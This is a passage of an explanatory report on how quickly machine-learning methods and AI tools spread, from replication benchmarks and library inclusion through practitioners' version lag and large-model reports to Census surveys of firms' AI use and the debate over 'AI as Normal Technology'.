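PaperBench, which Starace, Jaffe and colleagues published in 2025, tests whether an AI system can both write a paper's code and replicate its results. According to *RECLAIM* (2026), a newer test of the same kind, PaperBench uses 20 papers from ICML 2024, withholds the authors' code and grades each attempt against criteria drawn up with the original authors. The criteria form a tree in which a language model marks each of the smallest items pass or fail, and every larger item gets the weighted average of the items below it.

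Suppose a paper proposes an optimizer, and its tree has three main branches:

| Branch | Weight | Items below it | Branch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the optimizer | 3 | Update rule (weight 2): pass. Weight decay (weight 1): fail | 2/3 |
| Run the training | 1 | Training finishes: pass | 1 |
| Match the result | 2 | New optimizer beats the old one: fail | 0 |

The total is (3 × 2/3 + 1 × 1 + 2 × 0) ÷ 6, or 50 per cent. A cheaper version of the test, PaperBench Code-Dev, grades only the code and would give 67 per cent here. No library could use this optimizer, even though either score could pass for decent progress. With AdamW, for instance, a system that got this one item wrong could implement plain Adam instead.

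The scores from 2025 depended heavily on the program around the model. With o3-mini on Code-Dev, a simple agent (a model that can run commands and see the results) scored 5.1 per cent, a version that told the model to work step by step scored 16.4 per cent, and PaperCoder scored 45.1 per cent. With o3, a stronger model, PaperCoder reached 60.9 per cent. Getting the code to run and give the right results was harder. On ten of the papers, when graded on all the criteria, PaperCoder scored 28.5 per cent and the step-by-step agent 11.2 per cent.

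People find replication hard too. Hicsonmez and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Edward Raff tried to reimplement 255 papers without using the authors' code. He succeeded with 63.5 per cent, where success meant that at least three-quarters of a paper's claims held up. The rate was 85 per cent when the authors helped, which suggests many papers lack details that only the authors know.

Models have improved a great deal since 2025. *RECLAIM* describes CORE-Bench, in which agents rerun code that authors have released, as effectively saturated. Reproducing a paper without its code is still difficult. In *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), a test with 93 tasks from many scientific fields, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best average score, 59.1 per cent, after about six hours on each task. But it passed the 90 per cent threshold for a full reproduction on only 13 tasks. It did better at modelling (72.7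 per cent) and running the experiments (69.4 per cent) than at validating the results (52.8 per cent). The papers and criteria differ from PaperBench's, so the 59.1 per cent is not evidence of a lack of progress since PaperCoder.

Agents can also get further if they keep working until a check passes. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) tested agents on four papers, three times each, barred them from using the authors' code, and told them to continue until they had matched every result on a list. The title suggests more success than the PaperBenchX scores do, but four papers from one specialty are a small sample.

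Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on the research that comes before a method exists. They gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, and the papers' authors graded the work. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected the results because the agents had made no substantial progress on the questions. Two cases can't establish a general limit, but implementing a published method is much like the engineering that the agents did well, while finding out which published methods deserve a place in a framework is closer to the research at which they failed.

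### Whether cheaper code brings methods into libraries

These tests show that writing code for a new method now takes much less effort, but not that libraries will add more methods or add them sooner. None of the tests involved an AI system adding a method to an existing library, where the code has to work with the other features, pass the library's tests and satisfy a maintainer.

For many methods, such as AdamW, the code took little work to write. Writing it can explain only part of the lag. Methods reached verl a median of 25 days after publication, and their pull requests had been open for a median of ten days. If the two medians are roughly comparable, that leaves about two weeks for somebody to notice the paper, decide that the method is worth adding and write the code.

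The frameworks' recent history doesn't show the effect either. According to an estimate cited by Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, close to 30 per cent of projects on GitHub had adopted coding agents by early 2026. Over about the same period, the number of new methods that frameworks included within 180 days stayed roughly flat, while researchers published far more. AI tools may have helped with some of these inclusions, and the number might have fallen without those tools. But if writing code had been the main obstacle, the number should have risen.

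Making code faster to write could lengthen the wait for review. Suppose a library receives eight proposals a week and its reviewers can handle ten. If AI tools double the proposals to 16 and the reviewers work at the same pace, the backlog grows by six a week. After ten weeks it reaches 60, and a new proposal has to wait six weeks for review.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed a company under a "2x mandate" and concluded that AI writes code faster than people can review it. Reviewing colleagues' code is part of a paid job there. An open-source library that relies on volunteers has less control over how much time its reviewers spend, and many proposals to the reinforcement-learning frameworks were already going unanswered.

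Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a similar gap at a later stage, with AI tools raising coding activity far more than the number of software releases. Review may be holding releases back, but developers could also be putting more code into each release, or using AI for experiments they never meant to publish. A library with a fixed release schedule, such as PyTorch, would not release more often even if its contributors wrote more code.

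#### Maintainers' policies on AI-written code

Most maintainers who have a policy on AI-written code accept it under some conditions. Hora and colleagues found 245 policies among the 2,000 most popular repositories on GitHub and added 36 from other well-known projects. Of these 281 policies, 83.3 per cent permit or encourage AI-written code and 14.9 per cent forbid it. About two-thirds require substantial human involvement, which usually means that the contributor must understand, review and test the code. Nearly half require contributors to disclose that they used AI. The maintainers of Keras, a library for neural networks, want this disclosure in the pull request's description.

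A method's inventor presumably understands it, and so should have little trouble meeting these conditions. AI tools could therefore help authors propose their own methods. But somebody who told an agent to implement 50 papers by other people and submitted the results unread would break most of the policies.

Maintainers are also protecting themselves against poor contributions. The most common measure is to close such pull requests with little or no review, as scikit-learn's maintainers do, and the second most common is to ban the contributor. Some policies single out newcomers, such as that of mypy, a tool for checking Python programs, whose maintainers close new contributors' pull requests if they are mostly AI-generated with little human input. A similar rule could greatly affect verl, where newcomers opened nearly all the pull requests that added methods.

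These policies may change quickly. Hora and colleagues tracked 92 files devoted to AI policy. Maintainers had created 84 of them in 2026 and had already revised about half of the 92. The sample covers popular software of every kind, so machine-learning libraries may be stricter or more relaxed than the average.

#### Cheaper review, and users who skip the library

AI could also reduce the work of reviewing code. Hicsonmez and colleagues expect automated systems to produce reliable reports on whether code matches a paper, since this is easier than writing the code. A maintainer with such a report could spend less time checking the mathematics and more on the design. There is reason for caution, because PaperCoder's judge could hardly distinguish generated repositories from the authors' own when it had only the paper for reference. Such a report also wouldn't show whether enough people want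 the method or who will maintain the code in three years.

Practitioners might also stop waiting for libraries to add a method and instead ask an agent to add it to their own training script. For a changed coefficient, this may already take only minutes. The inclusion rate would then understate how many methods people can use. But each user would have to check the code alone, and a wrong loss function is hard to spot. When a library contains such a mistake, other users may find it, and one correction fixes it for everyone who upgrades.

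Later cohorts of reinforcement-learning methods should help show which of these effects is strongest. If writing the code was the obstacle, both the number of proposals and the share of methods included within 180 days should rise as agents improve. If review is the obstacle, proposals should rise while inclusions stay flat and waiting times grow. If users are adding methods to their own scripts instead, the number of proposals may not rise.

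## What practitioners install and run

A method can be in a library for years while most practitioners run something else. They may have an old version installed, work in a different library, or never turn the method on. Nobody can observe what every practitioner runs, but many share code, publish papers or describe how they trained a model.

### Old versions

PyTorch added Muon in version 2.9, released on 15 October 2025, 376 days after the method's speed record. A team that was running version 2.8 and upgraded every April would have got it on 15 April 2026, 558 days after the record. By then a newer version had been available for 182 days, a delay known as the team's technical lag. A team that upgrades once a year on an arbitrary date waits six months on average for a new feature.

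One upgrade often requires another. *Automated Deep Learning Optimization via DSL-Based Source Code Transformation* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) used PyTorch 2.0.1, from May 2023, and Python 3.8.10, from May 2021, for its experiments. PyTorch 2.9, which includes the Muon optimizer, doesn't run on Python 3.8. Anyone who kept that setup would have to move the project to a newer Python and check that every other package still worked before trying PyTorch's version of Muon.

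People who don't program in Python may wait longer because they need a binding, a package that lets them use a library from a different programming language. Li and Bezemer (2022), in *Studying Popular Open Source Machine Learning Libraries and Their Cross-Ecosystem Bindings*, found that only 36 of 146 popular libraries were available in the package collections of more than one language. For those 36, they gathered 155 packages, including the libraries' own Python packages, and searched each release's files to find which version of the library it supported. They measured technical lag as the number of days between a library's release and the matching release of the package.

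For packages that outsiders maintained, the lag was mostly between 22 and 163 days. The libraries' own organizations were much faster. The median was under a day in the main collections for Python, Java and JavaScript, but the JavaScript figure is misleading by itself. Li and Bezemer also calculated each package's coverage:

coverage = library versions that the package supports ÷ library versions released since the package began

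The median coverage in the JavaScript collection was zero. A package has a lag only for the versions it supports, so the median lag can again be short even when packages support very few versions. One Ruby package for dlib, a toolkit that includes machine-learning algorithms, had 13 releases but supported only 2 of the toolkit's 50 versions, a coverage of 4 per cent.

Some of the zeros may be failures to find a match, since about half the packages used none of their library's version numbers. The lags also contain errors. For example, MXNet 0.11.0 has a negative lag because it was available as a Python package 16 days before its developers tagged that version in the repository. The data are from January 2020 and cover versions rather than methods. Skipping a version does not harm users who wanted nothing in it.

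### Users of other libraries

People whose library lacks the method even in its latest version have to switch libraries or wait for theirs to add it. Switching can take a community years.

Users of Kaggle, Google's site for predictive modeling contests, also share notebooks, which are documents that combine code with its results. Bönisch and Losaria (2025), in *Kaggle Chronicles*, extracted the names of the packages that 5,357,315 versions of public notebooks loaded. TensorFlow, Google's library for neural networks, was ahead of PyTorch for years. PyTorch has been overtaking it only since late 2023, nearly seven years after PyTorch's public release in January 2017.

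PyTorch 2.0 made FlashAttention available through a general function in March 2023, 10 months after the FlashAttention paper was published. At the time, more Kaggle notebooks still used TensorFlow than PyTorch. TensorFlow users could not get the function by upgrading and would have had to rewrite their models and training code. Someone who moved from TensorFlow to PyTorch in December 2023 would have waited 19 months for the function.

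Kaggle contestants made an easier switch much faster. XGBoost dominated Kaggle's contests from 2015 to 2017, but its use fell sharply after 2018 as contestants moved to LightGBM, which Microsoft had released around the end of 2016. Both libraries train large sets of decision trees on tables of data and offer an interface like scikit-learn's, so a contestant could try LightGBM by changing a few lines of code and see within minutes whether the score improved. Contestants also had an unusually strong reason to try it, since small differences in accuracy decide who wins.

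Users of the reinforcement-learning frameworks also seem reluctant to switch. Pan found 59 public threads in which someone asked a framework's developers to add a named method. Eighteen concerned dynamic sampling, replaying a model's choice of sub-networks, or two corrections for mismatched probabilities, all of which several frameworks now include. Some of these requests may predate those additions. When another framework already had the method, the person asking apparently preferred to wait rather than switch.

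Kaggle is an imperfect sample of practitioners. Many of its users are students, who often copy tutorials, and Google's ownership may have kept TensorFlow popular there for longer than elsewhere. Some notebooks use PyTorch through another package without loading it by name. Bönisch and Losaria wrote their study for a Kaggle contest and say it has not been peer reviewed. Above all, the notebooks are public, so they would not include private work such as a bank's fraud detector.

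The count also records only the library's name, so it can't distinguish people training with AdamW from those using Muon. But the archive contains the notebooks' full code, and Bönisch and Losaria have already extracted the function calls from it. Counting the calls to particular optimizers each month would measure how long people take to start using a method after a library adds it.

### Faster code left unused

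Wang and colleagues looked for places where model code could use faster operators that already existed. An operator is one step of a model's calculation, such as adding two arrays. Many of the faster versions fuse several steps into one. Suppose a model randomly sets some entries of an array to zero (a training technique called dropout), adds a second array, and rescales the result. Each array occupies 100 megabytes. With separate operators, the chip's memory traffic is:

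| Step | Read | Written |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 100 MB | 100 MB |
| Addition | 200 MB | 100 MB |
| Rescaling | 100 MB | 100 MB |
| All three, fused | 200 MB | 100 MB |

The separate steps move 700 megabytes and the fused version 300, for practically the same result. FlashAttention saves time for a similar reason.

The researchers took nine such substitutions from open-source packages and a research project. Two of them then independently read the code of 199 models in Hugging Face's Transformers library, spending about 20 hours each, and marked every place where a substitution would work. They agreed on 96.9 per cent and settled the rest together. They give a total of 463 places, although their counts for the nine substitutions add up to 475:

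| Substitution | Places |
|---|---|
| Faster softmax, the step that turns scores into weights | 208 |
| Fused bias and GeLU, which finish a layer's calculation | 143 |
| Fused dropout, addition and rescaling | 80 |
| Fused image filter and rescaling | 35 |
| The other five, including three for attention | 9 |

Wang and colleagues trained nine of the models for 20 steps each to measure how much the substitutions would speed up training. They report that training was 22.7 per cent faster on average and used 10.5 per cent less memory, but elsewhere in the paper they give 15.3 and 6.8 per cent. Some substitutions didn't help. One was useful mainly for training across several chips, and in other cases the researchers suspect that PyTorch's ordinary operators had caught up. So the substitutions could have been tried in 463 places but wouldn't have saved time in all of them.

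The researchers blame the work involved, since a developer has to discover that the operator exists, find every place where it fits and edit each one without mixing up the variables. They wrote a program, Adopter, that found 453 of the 475 places and took 1.34 seconds on average to apply a substitution to a model. They inspected its edits and found 13 that were wrong. If a tool this fast could do most of the editing, labour may not have been the only obstacle. Hugging Face's maintainers had good reasons to keep plain code as the standard version, because millions of users would have to install each outside package and some fast operators run only on certain chips.

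Much of this code has changed since the study. Hugging Face has put the attention code of most models behind a common interface. Users can choose a faster implementation with one setting, and the default is PyTorch's attention function where possible. Many of the 208 softmax steps were probably inside attention, so this change would have made them unnecessary. PyTorch 2.0 also introduced a compiler that can fuse operators automatically, but users have to turn it on. Wang and colleagues doubted that compilers were a complete solution, because compilers tend to lag behind the newest operators and can apply a substitution in the wrong place.

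Repeating the count today would therefore probably find fewer places in the library, but it still wouldn't show what users run. A company that cares about speed may have replaced the slow operators in its private copy years ago, while another may still run the 2023 version unchanged.

### Optimizers in brain research

Scientists who use neural networks to study other subjects seldom invent optimizers, so their papers give some idea of what ordinary users choose. *Deep Learning-Based Electroencephalography Analysis* (Roy, Banville and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 156 papers, dated January 2010 to July 2018, that applied deep learning to electroencephalography (EEG), the recording of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. The share that used Adam, the optimizer that AdamW later modified, rose from 31.9 per cent of the papers from 2017 to 52.6 per cent of those from 2018.

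The paper introducing Adam appeared in December 2014, and TensorFlow included the method when Google released the library in November 2015. By 2017, researchers had been able to select Adam with one line of code for more than a year. On these figures, Adam took over three years from publication to reach half of the EEG papers, and most of that time passed after TensorFlow included it.

The true rise in Adam's use may have been smaller, because 47 per cent of all the papers don't name their optimizer. Roy and colleagues noticed that this share fell between 2017 and 2018. If 60 per cent of researchers had used Adam in both years, and the share who named their optimizer had risen from 53 to 88 per cent, Adam's reported share would have risen from 32 to 53 per cent without anyone changing optimizer. That would be a large improvement in reporting for a single year, so better reporting probably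 doesn't explain the whole rise. The review also covers only half of 2018, and with so few papers, a handful could change the result by several percentage points.

Some of the delay comes from publishing rather than from researchers' choices. A paper from 2018 may describe a model trained in 2016. Roy and colleagues included preprints but used the peer-reviewed version when there was one, which moves some choices to a later year. The field was also growing quickly, and newcomers may have started with Adam because tutorials recommended it, so the rise does not mean that individual researchers were abandoning older optimizers.

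Convolutional networks, which scan data for local patterns, also spread slowly into EEG research, according to the same review. They became famous after winning an image-recognition contest in 2012, but EEG researchers mostly used other designs until the end of 2014. Convolutional networks became the most common choice from 2015. Researchers also had to work out how to apply a method used on photographs to brain signals, whereas Adam needed no adaptation.

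Delays of this length also occur outside machine learning. In *Transfer of Technology from Statistical Journals to the Biomedical Literature*, Altman and Goodman (1994) traced medical journals' citations of influential papers on statistical methods and found that they typically took several years to become common. Medical researchers at the time often had to wait for statistical software to offer a new method, but the EEG researchers already had Adam in their libraries, so lack of software can explain much less of their delay. Citations are also a rough measure of use, since an author may run a method without citing its inventors. Because Altman and Goodman chose papers that became influential, the delays they measured, like inclusion lags, leave out methods that never spread.

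Private code is less of a problem here, because the aim is to describe published papers. But a review has to rely on what researchers choose to report. Only 19 per cent of the EEG studies released their code, so outsiders can't check which optimizer most of the others used.

### Developers of large models

Companies that train the largest models can write their own training software, so they don't have to wait for a public library. Pan looked for evidence of what they use in 13 technical reports, published between January 2025 and June 2026, on open-weight models with at least 100 billion parameters. Pan searched the reports for the 13 recent methods that three or more of the reinforcement-learning frameworks include. The list of methods counts four of DAPO's changes separately and includes methods that first appeared in model reports or a blog post.

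Between them, the developers reported using eight of the 13 methods:

| Model | Date of report | Training software | Widely included methods used | Months since publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M1 | June 2025 | Not stated | Dynamic sampling, averaging over tokens, handling of overlong answers | 3 |
| GLM-4.5 | August 2025 | slime | Dynamic sampling, averaging over tokens | 5 |
| LongCat-Flash-Thinking | September 2025 | Own | Higher clipping ceiling, Dr. GRPO, averaging over tokens | 6 |
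| LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 | January 2026 | Own | GSPO | 6 |
| MiniMax-M2 | May 2026 | Own | CISPO | 11 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | NeMo-RL | Masked importance sampling | 8 |

The last method in the table ignores tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the answer-writing software and the training software. The final column shows the time from when the methods became public to the date of each report, which is normally longer than the true delay. MiniMax, for instance, invented CISPO itself and released its first M2 model in October 2025, seven months before the report. The column could also understate the delay, because Pan read the latest version of each report and the developers may have added details after the first version.

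Four of the six reports appeared within six months of the methods they mention. In that time, the developers had to choose a method, train a very large model with it and write up the result. Adam took more than three years to reach half of a field, even though researchers there could turn it on with one line of code. A well-staffed laboratory seems to start using a published method much sooner than an ordinary user of a library does. The comparison favours the laboratories, though, because a method counts as adopted by them as soon as one of them uses it.

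Of the remaining seven reports, four mention none of the 13 methods. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-Nemotron predate most of the methods, Kimi K2's developers kept a formula from their previous model, and OpenAI gave no details for gpt-oss. No developer reported using REINFORCE++, SAPO or GDPO, though each is included in at least three frameworks. This is weak evidence that large developers avoid those methods, since a company may leave out of its report whatever it considers routine or valuable.

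#### Teams with their own software

Four of the 13 reports name one of the seven frameworks. A fifth names the predecessor of NeMo-RL, one names no software, and the other seven describe the developer's own system. In the first four cases, the model came from a group close to the framework, so its use is a weaker endorsement than adoption by an outside team would be. Nvidia develops both NeMo-RL and Nemotron, slime comes from the group behind the GLM models, and Ant Group has worked on both AReaL and the Ring and Ling models.

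Such a team can therefore use a method before any public framework includes it. Its engineers can read a preprint and change their code the same week, without persuading an outside maintainer or waiting for a release. They can also adapt the idea. DeepSeek's researchers gave their own name, "Keep Routing", to a way of replaying the choice of sub-networks, and the LongCat team changed how dynamic sampling draws its problems, so a search for the original names would miss both.

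These teams also drop some methods after testing them. MiniMax's researchers tried raising only the clipping ceiling, as in DAPO, and did not keep the change for MiniMax-M1. The Ring-1T team used truncated importance sampling, which caps the correction for mismatched probabilities, only as a comparison for their own masked version. All seven frameworks include the higher ceiling, and six include the truncated correction. Large developers may have good evidence about when such methods fail, but that evidence doesn't appear in a framework's list of options.

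The reports and the frameworks may overlap because maintainers add methods they have seen work in a large model, because developers try methods that a framework offers, or because both groups read the same papers. Pan doesn't claim to know which came first. But CISPO first appeared in the report on MiniMax-M1, and six frameworks now include it, so at least one method spread from a large developer to the public code.

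The 13 reports come from nine organizations and are not a complete set. Pan included only reports that mention reinforcement learning in the title or abstract. This excluded at least six others, including the report on Qwen3, the model from the team behind GSPO. Developers who publish no technical report are also missing.

The largest gap in the evidence is probably the work that falls between public notebooks and giant models. A hospital that fine-tunes a small model on confidential records, or a retailer that forecasts its sales, may publish neither code nor a paper. Download counts would not fill this gap, because automated testing systems can download the same package hundreds of times a day, while a company may download it once and share it among all its staff. Even an accurate count of installations would not show which optimizer people used.

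## Surveys of firms and the slower spread through business

Surveys can include organisations that publish neither code nor papers, such as some hospitals and retailers, but they cover AI as a whole rather than individual methods. About 22 per cent of firms in the main American survey were using AI in July 2026, more than three and a half years after ChatGPT was released.

### The Census Bureau's two questions

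The Business Trends and Outlook Survey represents all American businesses with employees, except farms, and produces new figures every two weeks, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2025).

From September 2023 to October 2025, the Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". In the first month, 3.7 per cent of firms said yes. The research group EIG gives 4.6 per cent for the beginning of 2024 and 10 per cent for September 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about use in any business function, and the share rose to 17.3 per cent.

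A bakery that used a chatbot only to write its advertisements could truthfully have answered no to the old question in September and yes to the new one in November. Some firms may have started using AI in between, but the share reporting AI use on the old question had been rising by less than 0.3 percentage points a month. Two months of growth at that pace would add about half a point, so nearly all of the 7.3-point jump must come from the new wording. If the two series are joined, AI use appears to have risen sixfold between 2023 and 2026, but much of that increase comes from the change in wording.

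The old figures can't be reliably rescaled to match the new ones, because nobody knows whether the ratio of firms using AI only for office work to firms using it in production was the same in 2023 as two years later. Multiplying the old figures by 1.73 would make the series meet in late 2025 and put September 2023 at 6.4 per cent, but that estimate assumes the ratio didn't change. The safe comparisons are within each series. Use rose from 3.7 to 10 per cent over two years on the old question, and from about 18 to 22 per cent over eight months on the new one. The second rise, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis (2026) reports in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, was not perfectly smooth. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) describes use as hovering between 17 and 20 per cent from mid-December to early May.

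These shares count a two-person shop and a national supermarket chain equally. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper from the Bureau, instead weights firms by their number of employees, which raises the share using AI from 18 to 32 per cent for November 2025 to January 2026. The higher figure is the share of employees who work at firms that use AI, some of whom may not use it themselves. A firm with 10,000 employees counts in full even if only its marketing department uses AI. Poleg's charts of the Bureau's data in *Data Dashboard* show that by August 2026, about a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest used AI.

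Firms have predicted their own use of AI quite well. At the start of 2025, about 9 per cent expected to be using it within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that the actual share at the end of June was in line with this. The following winter, 22 per cent expected to be using it within six months, and the actual share in July was close to that. The totals could match even if many firms dropped their plans and others adopted AI without having expected to, but firms' expectations still seem a reasonable guide to total use six months ahead.

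### Agents in large firms, and profits

McKinsey, a consultancy that sells advice on adopting AI, reports far higher figures. For *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people in May and June, and 89 per cent said their organization regularly used AI in at least one function.

Most of the gap between 89 and 22 per cent probably comes from who answered and what they were asked. The respondents in IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* came from 97 countries, and 36 per cent worked for organizations with annual revenue above $1 billion. Very few American businesses are that large. Of the 1,490 respondents who described their own use of AI, 654 were top executives, who may know their company's strategy better than its staff's daily work. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* likewise concludes that surveys disagree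 mostly because of how they measure adoption.

McKinsey's figures are more useful for tracking change because it ran a similar survey a year earlier. The share of large organizations that were scaling AI agents, meaning they had moved beyond experiments and pilots, rose from 27 to 40 per cent. Among smaller organizations it stayed at 22 per cent. These figures count any organization that is scaling agents in at least one function. The shares for individual functions are much lower. Among all respondents, 12 per cent were scaling agents in IT, the most common function, and 3 per cent in manufacturing.

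In 2026, 37 per cent of respondents attributed at least some of their organization's earnings before interest and taxes to AI, about the same share as the year before, although 80 per cent said that it had made them personally more productive. These productivity gains may not raise profits if staff spend the time they save on better work or leave it unused, or if competition leads firms to pass the savings on to customers. A year may also be too short for the effect to show up in the accounts. One respondent in five said that running costs had restricted their organization's use of AI.

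The finding that firms have bought AI without profiting from it may suit a company that sells help with that problem, though a vendor of AI would have preferred an upward trend. The flat result is also consistent with the respondents' poor record of predicting AI's effects. In 2025, 32 per cent expected AI to shrink their organization's workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14 per cent reported that it had. The firms in the Census Bureau's survey predicted much more accurately whether they would use AI.

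### AI-written code

Software developers took up AI much faster. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI wrote 29 per cent of the Python functions that American developers published on GitHub at the end of 2024. (A function is a self-contained block of code that does one task.) The share was about 5 per cent in 2022, according to *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*, a summary by the Complexity Science Hub, which led the study.

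Developers rarely mark which functions an AI wrote, so the researchers trained a classifier to identify them. They began with functions that people had certainly written, mostly from 2018, before capable AI coding tools existed. One language model described each function in English, and a second wrote a new function from the description alone, which produced pairs of human and AI functions that did nearly the same job. The researchers trained the classifier on these pairs using AdamW, an optimizer that, some eight years after its preprint, was a routine tool for people studying an entirely different question. Given one human function and one AI function from outside the training data, the classifier would rate the AI function as more likely to be AI-written about 96 per cent of the time.

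Even a good classifier gives a wrong total if nobody corrects for its mistakes. Daniotti and colleagues explain their correction in an earlier version of the paper, which put the American share at 30.1 per cent:

true AI share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

An example with invented figures shows how the estimate could go wrong. If the classifier flags 32 per cent of functions, and tests show that it catches 90 per cent of AI-written functions and wrongly flags 8 per cent of human ones, the corrected share of AI-written functions is (0.32 − 0.08) ÷ (0.90 − 0.08), or 29 per cent. But programmers' style changes, partly because they now read so much AI-written code. If the classifier wrongly flags 12 per cent of human functions today, the true share is 26 per cent. The estimate could also be too low. All the AI-written examples came from three OpenAI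 models, and if the classifier catches only 75 per cent of what current tools produce and still wrongly flags 8 per cent of human functions, the true share is 36 per cent.

The study covers only public Python functions in which a developer had changed more than 80 per cent of the lines. A company's private code might contain more AI-written functions or fewer. The estimates for other countries at the end of 2024 were 24 per cent in France, 23 in Germany, 20 in India, 15 in Russia and 12 in China, though many Chinese developers use a different hosting site. All of these figures predate most coding agents in use today.

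Developers' use of AI coding tools grew in jumps soon after the releases of GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and GPT-4, as we would expect when people can start using a tool the day it comes out. A developer needs little more than an account, can run the suggested code at once to see whether it works, and can delete it if it doesn't. Being easy to try, test and undo also helped FlashAttention and LightGBM spread.

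Output rose much less than the amount of AI-written code might suggest. The researchers compared each developer's activity in quarters of heavier and lighter AI use, and estimated that AI had raised the number of code contributions by 3.6 per cent. Experienced developers accounted for nearly all of the gain, though beginners used AI more. The true effect could differ, because developers may use AI more in quarters that would have been busy anyway. As in McKinsey's survey, though, people had adopted the tool well before it made a large difference to results.

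### What a firm has to change

Suppose an insurer wants an AI agent to settle small claims. The insurer first has to give the agent access to its policies, payment records and past correspondence, which may be stored in three old systems that use different customer numbers. Somebody must also decide which of these records the agent may see.

The insurer then has to redesign the work. If the agent drafts a decision in a minute but every draft goes to the same two clerks for approval, customers will wait about as long as before. Letting the agent settle claims alone would be faster, but the insurer is still responsible when the agent wrongly refuses one, and a regulator may ask why. The clerks need time to learn which kinds of claim the agent gets wrong. The insurer also needs evidence that the change is worthwhile. A bad decision may surface only months later, as a complaint or a lawsuit,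 so a short trial can make the agent look better than it is.

A developer trying a coding tool can skip most of this, but the insurer can't. It also has to do much of the work in order, because it has nothing to measure until the agent has data and somebody has decided what the agent may do.

The best survey evidence is about how firms redesign work. In the survey by Tinkoff and colleagues, 6 per cent of respondents reported significant value from AI and attributed at least 5 per cent of their organization's earnings to it. Nearly three-quarters of this group said that their organization had fundamentally redesigned its workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of other respondents. This fits the view that AI pays only after a firm reorganizes. But the group had only 92 people, and well-run firms might be better at both reorganizing and making money from AI. The same people also reported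 both the redesign and the earnings, so enthusiasts might have exaggerated both.

### Two centuries of slow adoption

Economists have measured much longer delays for earlier technologies. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies, in fields such as transport, telecommunications and electricity, across 166 countries and two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

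The researchers had records of how much each country used a technology over time, but often didn't know when it was first used there, so they inferred the date from the shape of the growth curve. In their model, use grows quickly when a technology is new to a country, because the country has few versions of it and each improved one adds a lot. Growth slows as versions accumulate, so how sharply the curve bends indicates how long ago the country started using the technology.

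Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft gave a mean of 47 years, but with a standard deviation of 39 years. Differences between technologies explained 54 per cent of the variance, and differences between countries only 18 per cent. Newer technologies spread faster than older ones throughout the two centuries, so the acceleration began long before computers. Later studies of more technologies found similar averages. Comin and Mestieri, in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*, estimated 42 years for 25 technologies, and *How do new technologies diffuse*, a working paper from the UN's intellectual property agency, estimated 41 years for 31.

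The two later studies also estimate how intensively a country uses a technology once it has arrived. If two countries got the telephone in the same year but one ended up with half as many per person, they have the same adoption lag but different intensities. This is similar to the difference between a library including a method and people running it. In the UN agency's paper, developing economies used the technologies about half as intensively as advanced ones.

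The 45-year lag is an average over rich and poor countries, and a country that invents a technology usually has it first, so the figure doesn't imply that AI will take 45 years to reach American firms. The sample also includes only major technologies that succeeded, so it has the same weakness as a table of famous optimizers. Still, the studies show that decades-long delays were normal even for inventions whose value hardly anyone doubts today.

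### "AI as Normal Technology" and its critics

The best-known argument that AI will follow this pattern is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. They divide the process into four stages, summarized in the commentary *Lab vs. Life*: researchers invent new techniques, companies build products with them, people and firms adopt the products, and organizations, laws and customs change to make good use of them. Each stage has its own speed limit, and inventing techniques faster does little to speed up the last stage.

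Factory electrification is their main historical example. Early owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor, left everything else where it was, and gained little. The large gains came decades later, once owners had rearranged whole factories around the production line, put small motors wherever the work needed them, and changed how they hired and trained people.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but most used it so seldom that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Their later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, adds that OpenAI was sending engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help them fit its models into their products. Customers would not need the engineers if the models worked without adaptation. Even heavy use of AI can leave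 the structure of work intact. The Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, according to Prospect, yet it employs 55 per cent more radiologists than it did when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton advised people to stop training them.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe the core of their thesis as almost a tautology, since AI has to be deployed before it can have effects. Few people would dispute that. The dispute is over their claim that the process will take decades, which doesn't follow from the four stages, since those could take four years or forty.

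Critics reply that a general-purpose assistant needs much less adaptation than an electric motor did. It can read the emails and fill in the forms that a firm already uses, so the firm doesn't have to change its procedures. Some researchers predict that advanced systems could act as "drop-in remote workers", according to the Carnegie Endowment. An agent would need access, instructions and supervision, as a new employee does, but a firm could set it up once and run a thousand copies, whereas it has to train every new employee.

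Adoption by individuals supports the critics. Generative AI reached 40 per cent of American adults within two years of its first mass-market product, while personal computers had reached about 20 per cent after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that computers were expensive and that the comparison ignores hours of use. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens calls their choice of measures selective, and separately argues that a transformation could be slow and still differ in kind from earlier ones. If so, the speed of adoption can't show whether AI is "normal".

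An example in Narayanan and Kapoor's own guide supports the other side. Nearly a year after companies first released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, hardly anyone was using them. This had looked like slow human learning, but use rose dramatically when OpenAI changed the default by building a switch into GPT-5 that automatically chose a thinking model when a question needed one.

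#### Which barriers a better model removes

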